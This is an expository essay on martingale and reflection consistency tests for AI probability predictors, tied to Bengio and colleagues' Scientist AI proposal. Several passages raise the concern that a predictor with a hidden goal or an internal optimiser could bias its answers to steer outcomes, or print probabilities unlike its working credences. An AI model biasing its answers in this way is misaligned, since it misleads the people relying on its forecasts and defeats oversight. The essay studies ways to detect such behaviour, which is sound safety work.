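# Martingale and reflection tests of a predictor's future beliefs

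## What the tests check

Martingale tests and reflection tests are consistency checks on a predictor, a system that takes a claim and a context and returns a probability. They compare the probability it gives today with the probabilities it will give later, after it has more evidence. The tests rely on an equality from probability theory, which philosophers debated as a rule for people long before anyone applied it to language models. The tests matter for AI safety because of a proposal to build AI systems that only predict and pursue no goals. A system with a hidden goal might bias its answers, and the biased answers might become inconsistent over time.

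Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance that a closed bridge will reopen by June. An engineer will publish an inspection report tomorrow, and the predictor gives a 60% chance that the report will be clean and a 40% chance that it will describe cracks. The predictor can also predict that it will put the chance of reopening at 70% after a clean report and 40% after a report of cracks. The average forecast it expects to give tomorrow is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%, although its forecast today is 50%.

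A predictor's answer can be expected to change, but the average direction of the change shouldn't be predictable in advance. If it is, either the current answer leaves out information the predictor already has, or later answers will contain something the inspection doesn't justify.

The fault also lets a trader take money from the predictor if its answers are prices at which it will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the claim comes true. A trader who knows its habits buys a ticket on the reopening today for 50 cents and sells it back tomorrow, gaining 20 cents after a clean report and losing 10 after cracks. To cover the possible loss, the trader also sells the predictor a side ticket today that pays 30 cents if the report is clean. The predictor gives a clean report a 60% chance, so it pays 18 cents for this ticket. The trader then makes 20 + 18 − 30 = 8 cents after a clean report and −10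 + 18 = 8 cents after cracks. This sure profit equals the drift, which is the predictor's expected later credence minus its present credence, or 58% − 50%.

Raising today's answer to 58%, lowering the answer after cracks from 40% to 20%, or lowering the chance of a clean report to one in three would each remove the drift, so the drift alone doesn't show which number is wrong. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) similarly says that a violation of the reflection principle, which is related to this equality, shows that something is incoherent but not how to fix it.

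### Where the equality comes from

A credence is the probability that a person or predictor gives a claim at a given time. Credences have static coherence if those given from the same state of information obey the probability axioms. For example, the credences that a claim is true and that it is false must add up to 100%. A partition is a list of possible evidence reports, exactly one of which will occur. The expected later credence is the average of the credences that would follow each report, weighted by the present probability of that report.

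Write A for the claim and E1 to Ek for the reports in the partition. Then:

```
P(A) = P(A and E1) + ... + P(A and Ek)
     = P(E1) × P(A | E1) + ... + P(Ek) × P(A | Ek)
     = P(E1) × (credence in A after E1) + ... + P(Ek) × (credence in A after Ek)
```

The first line holds because exactly one report will occur, so each way for A to be true falls under exactly one report. The second uses the definition of conditional probability, and the two lines together are the law of total probability. The third adds an assumption about behaviour: once a report arrives, the predictor's new credence in A will equal its current credence in A conditional on that report. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* traces this argument to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and stresses that the reports must form a partition. If more than one report could arrive, or none, the weights would no longer add up to 1 and the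 sum would not be a proper average.

For example, a predictor gives 30% to the claim that a well is contaminated and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on evidence. A test comes back positive for 80% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones, so the chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A positive result raises the credence to 0.24/0.31, about 77.4%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.06/0.69, about 8.7%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.30, the same as the credence before the test.

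In this example the credence has a 69% chance of falling. The equality allows this because it only concerns the average, and a likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise. Seeing the credence fall as predicted for a single well would be no reason to fault the predictor.

### Sequences

Evidence mostly arrives in pieces, so a predictor's credences form a sequence. The sequence has the martingale property if, at every step and whatever has happened so far, the current credence equals the expected value of the next one. The word "martingale" comes from gambling, and *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), a paper about how language models choose their next words, describes a martingale as a fair game in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

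The property must hold whatever has happened so far. Suppose the well's first test was positive and the credence is now 77.4%. A second, independent test will move it to 96.5% (a 64.2% chance) or 43.2% (a 35.8% chance). The average is again 77.4%, so there is no expected drift back toward the original 30%. A predictor that jumps at every piece of news and then reliably slides halfway back violates the property. The step-by-step version is therefore more demanding than a comparison of the first answer with the last, in which the upward and downward slides might cancel.

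*Martingale Foresight Sampling* also states a standard theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob that applies even when the martingale property fails. Any sequence with finite averages splits in exactly one way into a starting value, a martingale, and a trend that an observer could compute one step ahead. Drift is the amount that trend changes at each step.

The equality also holds when the predictor has some freedom to choose when to stop collecting evidence. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, imagines a slightly crooked scientist who won't fake data but will stop experimenting as soon as the results favour her pet theory, or after a dozen experiments at the latest. She still shouldn't expect to end up more confident than she began, provided that she updates rationally and bases the decision to stop only on the data she has so far. In the well example, suppose the tester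 stops at the first positive result and runs two tests at most. The tester's final probability is 77.4% with a chance of 31%, 43.2% with a chance of 11.1%, and 2.1% with a chance of 57.9%. The average is still 30%, because stopping early on good news leaves more bad news in the remaining cases.

A martingale is defined relative to a stream of information, and for AI systems the choice of stream is not obvious. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for a language model relative to a question and the series of answers the model has generated to it, with no outside information. A model could presumably satisfy the property on that stream and violate it on real observations, or the reverse.

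### Three checks that get run together

The last line of the derivation replaces conditional probabilities with later credences. This step is easy to miss, but testing a predictor's conditional probabilities is different from testing its later credences.

The conditional-answer check tests only static coherence, because the predictor gives every answer from the same information and never receives the reports it is asked about. The tester asks for the probability of the claim, the probability of each report, and the probability of the claim given each report. The direct answer should equal the average of the conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of the reports. The residual is the difference between the direct answer and this average.

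The updated-answer check puts the actual report into the predictor's context, asks again, and averages those answers instead. Suppose the bridge predictor answers 70% when asked to suppose a clean report and 20% when asked to suppose a report of cracks. The weighted average is 50%, so the predictor passes the conditional-answer check. But when it is given an actual report of cracks, it answers 40%. If it answers 70% after an actual clean report, the weighted average of its updated answers is 58%, so it fails the updated-answer check.

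The probability axioms allow this. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains that the usual coherence arguments concern probabilities held at a single time, whereas an updating rule has to connect two times. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) likewise notes that, without further assumptions, no coherence argument obliges a gambler to use today's conditional probabilities as tomorrow's probabilities. Whether a rational predictor must satisfy the equality depends on whether those assumptions hold. Good conditional answers are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a predictor updates well.

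The reflection principle, proposed by van Fraassen in 1984, relates a predictor's present credences to its own later ones. Given that its later credence in a claim A will be r, the predictor's present credence in A should be r. In symbols, P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r, for every r that has some chance of being the later credence. By the law of total probability, the present credence must then equal the average of the possible later credences, weighted by their chances. *Redesigning quantum theory* derives this average version as a corollary in the same way. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) quotes van Fraassen's wording in order to reject the principle.

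The converse fails, because a predictor can pass the updated-answer check and still violate reflection. Suppose two reports are equally likely, and the evidence warrants 0.7 after the favourable one and 0.3 after the unfavourable one. The predictor exaggerates, answering 0.9 or 0.1 instead. Its average later answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches its present answer of 0.5, so it passes the updated-answer check. Now suppose the predictor learns that its later answer will be 0.9. It can infer that the report is the favourable one, which warrants 0.7, but reflection requires 0.9. Reflection therefore fails by 0.2. It fails by the same amount when the later answer will be 0.1, since the evidence then warrants 0.3.

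The moves away from the present credence still cancel if they are all stretched or shrunk by the same factor, so the average doesn't change, as long as every answer stays between 0 and 1. The table compares five predictors in this setting, all of which give conditional answers of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Answer today | Updated answers | Conditional-answer check | Updated-answer check | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
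| 0.5 | 0.7 or 0.3 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.4 | passes | fails (average 0.6) | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.5 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 or 0.3 | fails (average 0.5) | fails (average 0.5) | passes |

The predictor that always answers 0.5 passes every test, because its later answer gives it no new information and conditioning on that answer leaves its forecast unchanged. The predictor that gives 0.6 today satisfies reflection, but the average of its expected later answers is not 0.6. Reflection implies the average version of the test only for a predictor with static coherence, because the derivation uses the law of total probability. We can't assume that real AI systems have static coherence, so it seems safer to run the checks separately than to rely on reflection to cover the rest.

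The exaggerator, which moves to 0.9 or 0.1, passes only because the tester asked about a single claim. The tester can easily catch it, without asking about its own future answers, by adding a second claim, "A is true and the favourable report arrives". Today that claim should get 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. After the favourable report it is equivalent to A, so the exaggerator gives it 0.9, and after the unfavourable report it gives 0. The average is 0.45, which leaves a residual of 0.10. The predictor that never moves also fails on this claim, because its average would be 0.25. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) proves the general result that if the expected later probability must equal the present one for all events, Bayes's rule is the only way of updating that complies.

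### Whose average

So far the weights have come from the predictor's own probabilities. It gave a clean inspection report a 60% probability, and the expected later credence used that weight whether or not it was sensible. A tester can instead collect many cases, wait for the evidence, and average the answers the predictor actually gives afterward. The two procedures look similar, but their results can differ greatly.

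In the well example, the predictor gives 30% to contamination and updates by Bayes's rule, so by its own probabilities the expected drift is zero. But if half of the wells in the district are contaminated, 45% of the tests come back positive, not the 31% that the predictor's probabilities imply. The average credence after testing is then 0.45 × 0.774 + 0.55 × 0.087, or about 40%. An observer with the records sees a predictable upward trend of ten points on average, even though the predictor has no internal fault, because its starting probability was wrong.

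A test over real events also tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often claims come true. The link is even closer for reflection. The reflection condition is "on the supposition that the later answer is r, the probability is r". If real frequency replaces the predictor's own probability, this becomes "of the claims that later receive the answer r, a fraction r are true", which is the definition of calibration for the later answers.

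*Martingale Score* (2025) uses observed changes in a language model's beliefs. It fits a line across many cases, relating each change to the belief the model started from, and the slope should be zero if starting beliefs don't predict the changes. The slope describes how the model's answers moved in those cases, but it can't show that the model's own probabilities implied the movement, since nobody asked the model for them. The difference matters a lot for finding a hidden goal, because ignorance of the world can produce drift in the records, while drift under the predictor's own probabilities means that its answers conflict with each other.

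### The Scientist AI Predictor

These tests are attractive because of a proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) for Scientist AI, a system that explains the world but takes no actions to change it. A world model proposes causal theories and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Each well-posed query has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, and the system carries no memory from one query to the next. Having a single correct answer is a safety feature because a system free to pick among several equally good answers could pick the one that steers events toward a particular outcome.

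*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the later design, which concentrates on one component, the Predictor. It takes a context x and a claim y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training should bring Q close to the Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset. The dataset marks each record either as a fact, such as a direct measurement, or as an act of communication, so that a record of a source asserting X never counts as a record that X is true. Training may not reward or select a Predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers. The paper calls a Predictor with no stake in those outcomes "disinterested". It states requirements for such a system and argues from them that dangerous Predictors should be rare, but it doesn't report a trained Predictor.

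The predictor's builders have good reason to want a test that works from the outside. Their 2025 paper conceded that a system which only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. A system that optimised for long-run accuracy, for instance, might try to make the world more predictable. The 2026 paper adds that the formal version of having no stake in outcomes is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. It also leaves open the worry that an optimiser inside the network's weights could give coherent explanations for most things while steering the answers that matter for safety.

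The posterior generally takes too much computation to calculate, so testers can't compare Q's answers with it directly. But it is a single probability distribution, so it satisfies the law of total probability exactly. If Q gives a claim 50% while its own answers about the evidence average to 58%, at least one of those answers departs from the posterior, and the tester learns this without knowing the right value of any of them. The average should be weighted by Q's own probabilities for the evidence, since Bengio and colleagues distinguish the posterior from the true distribution of events. A Predictor that matches a posterior built on thin data will be honest in their sense but still wrong about the wells.

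For a system without memory, what "later" means depends on how the evidence arrives. If it arrives in the context, Q(A | E) is both the conditional answer and the updated answer, so the two checks are the same unless the wording differs, say between a measured fact and a report that somebody claimed it. The 2026 design also allows evidence to arrive through a new training run on a larger dataset. The later credence then belongs to a different trained network, and the updated-answer check compares two Predictors.

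## When a rational predictor owes the equality

The derivation of the equality assumed that once a report arrives, the predictor will adopt the credence it now has conditional on that report. This rule is called conditioning. It is less obvious that a predictor must still satisfy the equality if it doubts it will follow the rule. The statistician Michael Goldstein, in 1983, and van Fraassen, in 1984, both argued that it must. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) credits both with the claim and adds that Goldstein defended a stronger version by the same argument. The name "reflection" comes from van Fraassen.

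### The bets against a foreseen shift

The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. In a diachronic Dutch book, the person makes the bets at different times.

Maher illustrates the argument with a drinker who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks she would be certain that she could. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will have ten drinks tonight. A trader offers her one bet now, and a second later if she gets drunk. The table gives her winnings in dollars.

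| | She stays sober | She drinks and can drive safely | She drinks and can't drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Second bet | not offered | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

While sober, she gives the middle column no chance, so she expects the first bet to earn her 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 50 cents. Once drunk, she is certain that the second bet will win her a dollar. She accepts each bet when the trader offers it and loses a dollar in every case.

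The same scheme works against the exaggerator, the predictor that answers 90% after a favourable report that warrants only 70%. The trader buys a ticket from it today for 70 cents, which pays $1 if the claim is true and is refunded if the later answer isn't 90%. The two also make an even 10-cent bet, which the trader wins if the later answer isn't 90%. If the later answer is 90%, the trader sells the ticket back for 90 cents, gaining 20 cents on the ticket and losing 10 on the side bet. Otherwise the trader gets the refund and wins the side bet, so the profit is 10 cents either way. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) shows that the sure loss is generally the chance of the later answer times the gap between that answer and the present credence conditional on that answer, which here is 0.5 × 0.2.

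### Foreseen drugging and foreseen forgetting

If the argument works, it also applies to people who have excellent reasons to distrust their later opinions. Ulysses, who knows he will sail past the sirens, believes now that steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but expects to believe while he hears their song that it would bring him peace and happiness. Under Reflection, he should treat that later belief as a guide today. Briggs retells David Christensen's case of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone certain of taking LSQ tomorrow would have to be 99% confident today that they will be able to fly then.

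William Talbott's 1991 counterexample to reflection relies on ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. A diner eating spaghetti is nearly certain that she is eating it. Later she will have forgotten the meal and will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she ate it that night will be 10%. That credence will be reasonable given what she then knows, but reflection would require her to doubt, during the meal, that she is eating spaghetti.

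In a variant by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin and take the traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the trip with memories of mountains. Suppose she can see that she is on the mountain path. Her memories will be intact and accurate when she arrives, but she would have had the same memories after a sea voyage, so her credence that she came by the mountains will fall to one half.

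Maher adds that accepting reflection in these cases would make it rational to take mind-altering drugs. Suppose a bet on a fair coin toss wins $1 if the guess is right and loses $2 if it is wrong, so nobody should take it. Suppose also that a free drug makes people certain of heads or certain of tails, at random. Someone who obeyed reflection would think the coin would land on whichever side the drug made her certain of, so she would expect to make $1 by taking the drug and betting. But the drug only gives her a random guess, so she would lose 50 cents on average.

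### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defended the principle again, this time without relying on bets. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight by a written procedure. Under that procedure, every possible set of overnight data leads to a morning forecast below 20%. The evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, so it is defective.

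From this van Fraassen draws a more general principle, that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions the person might come to hold. He applies it to the expected value of any quantity, which makes it strong enough to give the equality. Applied only to the credence in A, it looks too weak, because the bridge predictor, at 50% today and at 70% or 40% tomorrow, stays within the range. To get the equality, take a payment that is zero unless the later credence in A turns out to be r, in which case it is 1 − r if A is true and −r if A is false. Whatever the later credence is, the later self will value this payment at zero. The range therefore contains only zero, so the present value must also be zero, which requires the present credence in A, given that the later one is r, to be r.

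Van Fraassen has two answers to the counterexamples about sirens and drugs. If the change is within a person's control, she should commit herself to preventing it. His example is a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and whose own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict his own conversion. If the effect is too strong to resist, van Fraassen says that what the person later expresses is no more an opinion than words spoken in sleep, so the reflection principle doesn't apply to it.

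This saves the principle, but a tester must still decide which of a predictor's outputs count as its opinions. His answer on forgetting is also harder to use. He suggests that a person who has forgotten should have a definite view about how often she ate a certain food, but a completely vague view about whether she ate it on any particular day. Such a vague view wouldn't conflict with any other view. A predictor that must return a single number can't be vague in this way, so Talbott's case still seems to count against the principle for AI systems.

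Spohn (2023) instead adds a second, backward-looking principle to cover forgetting and other changes for the worse. One natural way to apply this to the diner is to have her later self defer to her earlier self. If she finds a note recording that she was once 99% sure of the spaghetti, she should go back to 99%.

### What the bets show

Maher thinks the betting argument fails because the drinker can look ahead. While sober, she knows that the trader will offer the second bet and that she will take it. So the first bet is worth −$1 to her, and she should turn it down. If she isn't sure the second bet is coming, she might accept the first, but then she is only risking a loss, which isn't irrational.

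Maher distinguishes expecting a shift from choosing to cause it. The drinker does nothing wrong by predicting that drink will distort her judgment, but choosing the distortion is usually a mistake, as with the coin-toss drug. Maher proves that, other things being equal, an act leading to a shift that violates reflection never has a higher expected value than an alternative that would teach the person at least as much without such a shift.

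The proviso matters because it can be rational to talk to someone who will make you overconfident. Suppose a persuasive friend has a 90% chance of being right about the coin, and anyone who talks to him becomes certain that he is right. Talking to him leads to a violation of the equality, but the bet, which wins $1 or loses $2, is then worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents on average. Without him, no bet is worth making.

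Briggs objects to a different part of the argument. She holds that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it loses in every possible world, including worlds where the bettor's beliefs would have been different. The drinker's bets don't meet this standard. If she stays sober, she loses her dollar and the second bet never takes place, but in a world where she got drunk and couldn't drive, the first bet alone would have paid her $2. Her loss is certain only because her own credences determine which bets she makes.

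Briggs calls her condition self-doubt, meaning a suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but a person who only believes that she does so might be right and may have good evidence for it. Likewise, a person who breaks the rule of conditioning is incoherent, while a person who violates reflection only doubts whether she will follow that rule.

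I think this is the most useful distinction here for testing an AI predictor... 

because it tells the tester where to look for the fault. A predictor that forecasts its own later errors and discounts them is reasoning well about a defect. The defect itself lies in the later answers.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla denies that violating reflection leads to a sure loss. The trader has to offer the second bet exactly when the drinker's credence has shifted. If he wrongly takes her to be sober, he doesn't offer it and she keeps the $2 from the first bet, so the loss is certain only if he can read her credences without error. Rescorla shows that the corresponding argument for conditioning doesn't need this assumption. It can be rebuilt for cases where the bettor and the trader both become certain of the same false report. In those cases, someone who conditions and obeys the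 probability axioms is safe from a sure loss even if she violates reflection.

His objection is weaker against a predictor that prints its probabilities, because the trader can read them. The objection matters again if the printed probabilities can differ from the credences that guide the system's behaviour.

A more radical view implies that people need not satisfy the equality at all. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that when we judge rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He notes that this conflicts with both conditioning and reflection. Briggs, however, thinks that people need some coherence over time to plan and draw inferences. Whoever is right, the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose must satisfy the equality, at least when the evidence arrives in its context, because its conditional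 and updated answers are then the same.

### The qualified principle

Briggs's replacement, Qualified Reflection, keeps the original formula but applies it only to an agent who is certain that she will update by conditioning and that the evidence she comes to accept will be true. Briggs also assumes that the possible reports form a partition, that the agent knows her own present credences, and that she can be certain that conditioning is the right rule. The formula then follows from the probability axioms. The agent can later have credence r in a claim only after a report on which her present conditional credence in that claim is r, and the average of those conditional credences is r.

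Van Fraassen argued that anyone who updates by conditioning automatically satisfies reflection. Rescorla, following Jonathan Weisberg, replies that the agent must also be certain that she will condition and that she will know her later credences.

Hardly anyone has that kind of certainty, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else, which she calls Distorted Reflection:

```
P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D
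```

D is the average amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. For the exaggerator, D is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. In Briggs's version of the persuasive friend example, the friend has a 90% chance of knowing how the coin landed and otherwise guesses, so he is right 95% of the time. The listener will be completely certain, so D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If she now supposes that she will come to believe the coin landed heads, she should be 95% confident that it did. If LSQ produces its confidence whatever the evidence, D cancels the whole effect of learning about the later belief, and the agent's current credence should not change.

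This formula also follows from the axioms, so it can't further test a predictor that already has static coherence. But a tester can use it to calculate how large a gap the predictor's expected errors would justify.

A predictor that foresees changing its mind may still have to satisfy the equality. Briggs discusses a small-town scientist who has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs argues that if she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the evidence to arrive. The same applies to a predictor that can foresee good evidence lowering its forecasts of breakthroughs.

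### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed a defence of conditioning that doesn't rely on bets. He judges credences by how close they are to the truth. One common penalty is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false.

Suppose a predictor gives a claim 50% today and plans to give it 70% tomorrow, although no evidence will arrive in between. If the claim is true, its penalties add up to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If the claim is false, they add up to 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. If it answered 60% on both days, its penalties would total 0.32 if the claim is true and 0.72 if it is false. Both totals are lower by 0.02, so the predictor can see in advance that its plan is worse.

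When evidence will arrive, a predictor minimises the same penalty in expectation by planning to condition on that evidence. If its present credence in the claim given some report is q, planning to answer x instead of q after that report adds (x − q)² to the expected penalty. The bridge predictor gave 20% on the supposition of cracks and then 40% after an actual report of cracks, so the second answer adds 0.04 to the expected penalty calculated from its first answer.

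The argument compares plans, so it applies only to someone who can choose her later credence. The drinker can't, because her drunken credence will be 100% whatever she does now. Raising her sober credence to match would only move it further from what she takes to be the truth. Like Maher's argument, this one counts against adopting a bad way of updating, but not against predicting that she will have one.

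### Reports that overlap, and reports that mislead

Even a predictor that tries to condition can break the equality if it has the wrong list of possible reports. The Monty Hall problem is an example. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the prize is and opens one of the other two doors, never the one with the prize. If the prize is behind neither of those two, he tosses a coin to choose which to open.

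When the host opens door 3, a naive predictor conditions on "the prize is not behind door 3" and raises its credence in door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. It would do the same if he opened door 2, so its credence in door 1 is certain to rise. A trader can buy a ticket from the predictor beforehand that pays $1 if the prize is behind door 1, sell it back afterward, and make about 17 cents every time.

The conditional probability is correct, since (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2, but the listed reports don't form a partition. "Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the prize is behind door 1, and their probabilities add up to 4/3. A tester who used those probabilities as weights would get 2/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and would find a residual of 1/3 for a coherent predictor. "The host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" do form a partition. Each has a probability of 1/2, and the probability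 of door 1 stays at 1/3 after either.

The correct update also depends on how the host chooses. If he opens door 3 whenever the rules allow it, he does so with probability 2/3, and the probability of door 1 then does rise to 1/2. If he opens door 2 instead, the prize must be behind door 3, and the probability of door 1 falls to zero. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which equals the prior, as it should.

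A predictor can also be wrong about which report it received. Suppose a bridge predictor gives a clean report a 60% chance and would answer 70% after a clean report and 20% after a report of cracks, for an average of 50%. Suppose also that it will misread a random quarter of the crack reports as clean. It will then read 70% of reports as clean, and if it answers as though every reading were correct, its average later answer will be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55%.

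If the predictor knows about the risk, it can condition on "the report looks clean to me" instead. That evidence supports a probability of only 0.44/0.7, or about 63%, and the average returns to 50%. Briggs's requirement that the evidence be true rules out the first way of updating but allows the second, as long as the predictor can tell how the report looks to it.

### A checklist for testers

Before treating a gap between today's answer and the average later answer as a fault, a tester should check five conditions.

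1. The possible reports are fixed in advance, and exactly one of them will arrive. A language model with a search tool can break this condition if the search might return nothing, or several documents at once. A tester breaks it by reading a file first and pasting in a striking passage, because the choice of passage is then evidence too, like the host's choice of door. The list should include "no report" and should describe what will appear in the context and how it gets there.

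2. The predictor updates by conditioning, and nothing else alters its answers between the two times. An altered system prompt, such as a new instruction to be cautious, works like the drug in the counterexamples. So can further fine-tuning or a change of model version. But if the model, its settings and its instructions are all the same, a failure to condition is the very fault the test is looking for and can't excuse the gap.

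3. Nothing has dropped out of the context. A long conversation may overflow the context window, or the software may replace the early part with a summary. The model is then in the diner's position, and its later answer may be the best one available from what is left. The tester should save the full input at both times and confirm that the later one contains everything in the earlier one.

4. The claim is the same both times. "The bridge will reopen within thirty days" has one deadline on 1 May and another on 15 May. A changed date in the system prompt can have the same effect on words like "today" or "the current mayor". Writing out dates and names in full removes the problem.

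5. Asking the question doesn't change the outcome. If a language model's forecast that a bank will probably fail reaches depositors, they may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. The model's later answer should then rise, unless its first answer already allowed for publication. The tester can keep the first answer away from anyone able to affect the event, or ask for both probabilities on the supposition that the forecast is public.

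## Testing with evidence the tester supplies

The conditional-answer and updated-answer checks require a tester to write the evidence as well as the questions. The example here is the bridge predictor again, with new numbers and a third possible report. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a claim with a fixed deadline and a clear rule for settling it, such as "cars will be able to cross the bridge on 30 June 2027".

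2. List the possible reports so that exactly one will arrive. Tomorrow the engineer will file a form with the box "no cracks" ticked, or file one with the box "cracks" ticked, or file no form by 5 p.m.

3. In separate calls, ask for the probability of the claim, the probability of each report, and the probability of the claim on the supposition that each report arrives.

4. Put each report into the context as something that has happened, using a new call each time, and ask for the probability of the claim again.

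With three reports this takes ten calls. The engineer's report is a form with one box ticked, so that it gives the predictor only a verdict. A letter might also give the length of the cracks, and the predictor would then be right to answer differently from when it is asked only to suppose "cracks".

At most one of the three reports will turn out to be real, so the tester has to invent the others. A model that recognises a report as invented has good reason to discount it, so its updated answers will move too little. Using invented places reduces this risk, because the model can't compare the report with anything it remembers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) replaced the real names in a set of factual claims with made-up ones so that models couldn't answer from memory.

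Asking each question in a separate call makes the test much harder to pass. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models for forecasts that had to obey simple rules, such as giving equivalent questions equal answers. When each question had its own chat, the forecasts broke the rules more than half the time for almost every pairing of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one scenario out of thirty. With its earlier forecasts in context, a model can make later ones consistent with them. Separate calls also match the memoryless Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

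### Two residuals from one set of answers

Suppose the predictor gives the claim 54% today and answers the other questions as follows.

| Report | Probability of the report | Answer on the supposition | Answer after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No cracks" ticked | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| "Cracks" ticked | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| No form | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Weighted average | | 0.50 | 0.574 |

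The conditional residual is 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04, and the updated residual is 0.54 − 0.574 = −0.034. Both look small, but they have opposite signs, so they differ by 0.074. Today's answer cancels out of that difference, which comes entirely from the change between supposing a report and reading it, a change that no static check can detect.

The tester should also compare the last two columns row by row, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Here the gaps are 6, 14 and 1 points. The largest is for "cracks", after which the predictor's answer is 14 points higher than it said it would be. If the predictor had instead answered 76% after "no cracks", 10% after "cracks" and 45% after no form, the weighted gaps would sum to 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0, and the two residuals would be equal.

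### Averaging probabilities, not log-odds

Researchers often measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A move from 1% to 2% is much smaller in percentage points than a move from 33% to 50%, but each roughly doubles the odds, so both are about 0.7 in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

But present credence equals expected later credence only when both are expressed as probabilities. In the earlier well example, a predictor gives contamination 30%, and a test will move it to 77.4% (a 31% chance) or 8.7% (a 69% chance). In log-odds, it starts at −0.85 and will move to 1.23 or −2.35. The weighted average is 0.31 × 1.23 − 0.69 × 2.35 = −1.24, which corresponds to a probability of 22%. A tester who averaged log-odds would therefore report an expected fall from 30% to 22%, even though the predictor follows Bayes's rule exactly. If the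 claim were that the well is clean, the same mistake would produce a rise from 70% to 78%.

The remedy is to average the probabilities first and convert afterward, as Potash does:

```
residual = log-odds(direct answer) − log-odds(weighted average of answers)
```

For the bridge, this gives a conditional residual of 0.16 and an updated residual of −0.14.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Potash treats any answer below 1% as 1% and any answer above 99% as 99%. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9% instead, the mean residual of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, rises from 0.26 to 0.37.

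### Separating noise from persistent error

A language model may answer 50% to "What is the probability that the bridge will reopen?" and 55% to "How likely is it that the bridge will reopen?" Its residual then changes with the wording, so a tester who asks only once can't tell an unstable answer from an inconsistent judgment.

Suppose the tester uses three wordings and gets residuals of 0.30, −0.20 and −0.10 for one claim. They average to zero, so the model's answers vary with the wording but show no consistent error. For another claim, the residuals are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30. These are all positive and close together, which suggests a real inconsistency that asking again won't remove.

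Averaging over three wordings shrinks the noise but doesn't eliminate it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, its variance is 0.09, and the average of three wordings still has a variance of 0.03. A perfectly coherent model would then show a typical residual of about 0.17, the square root of 0.03. Potash corrects for this by estimating the noise variance from the differences between wordings and subtracting a third of it:

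```
(persistent residual)² = mean over items of (average residual)² − (noise variance) / 3
```

If the mean square in this example were 0.07, the persistent residual would be the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. When the subtraction gives a negative number, Potash records zero.

A persistent residual can be a lean, where direct answers are all too high or all too low, or a spread, where they are too high on some items and too low on others. A fixed correction could remove a lean but not a spread. In the formula, (persistent residual)² is roughly lean² + spread².

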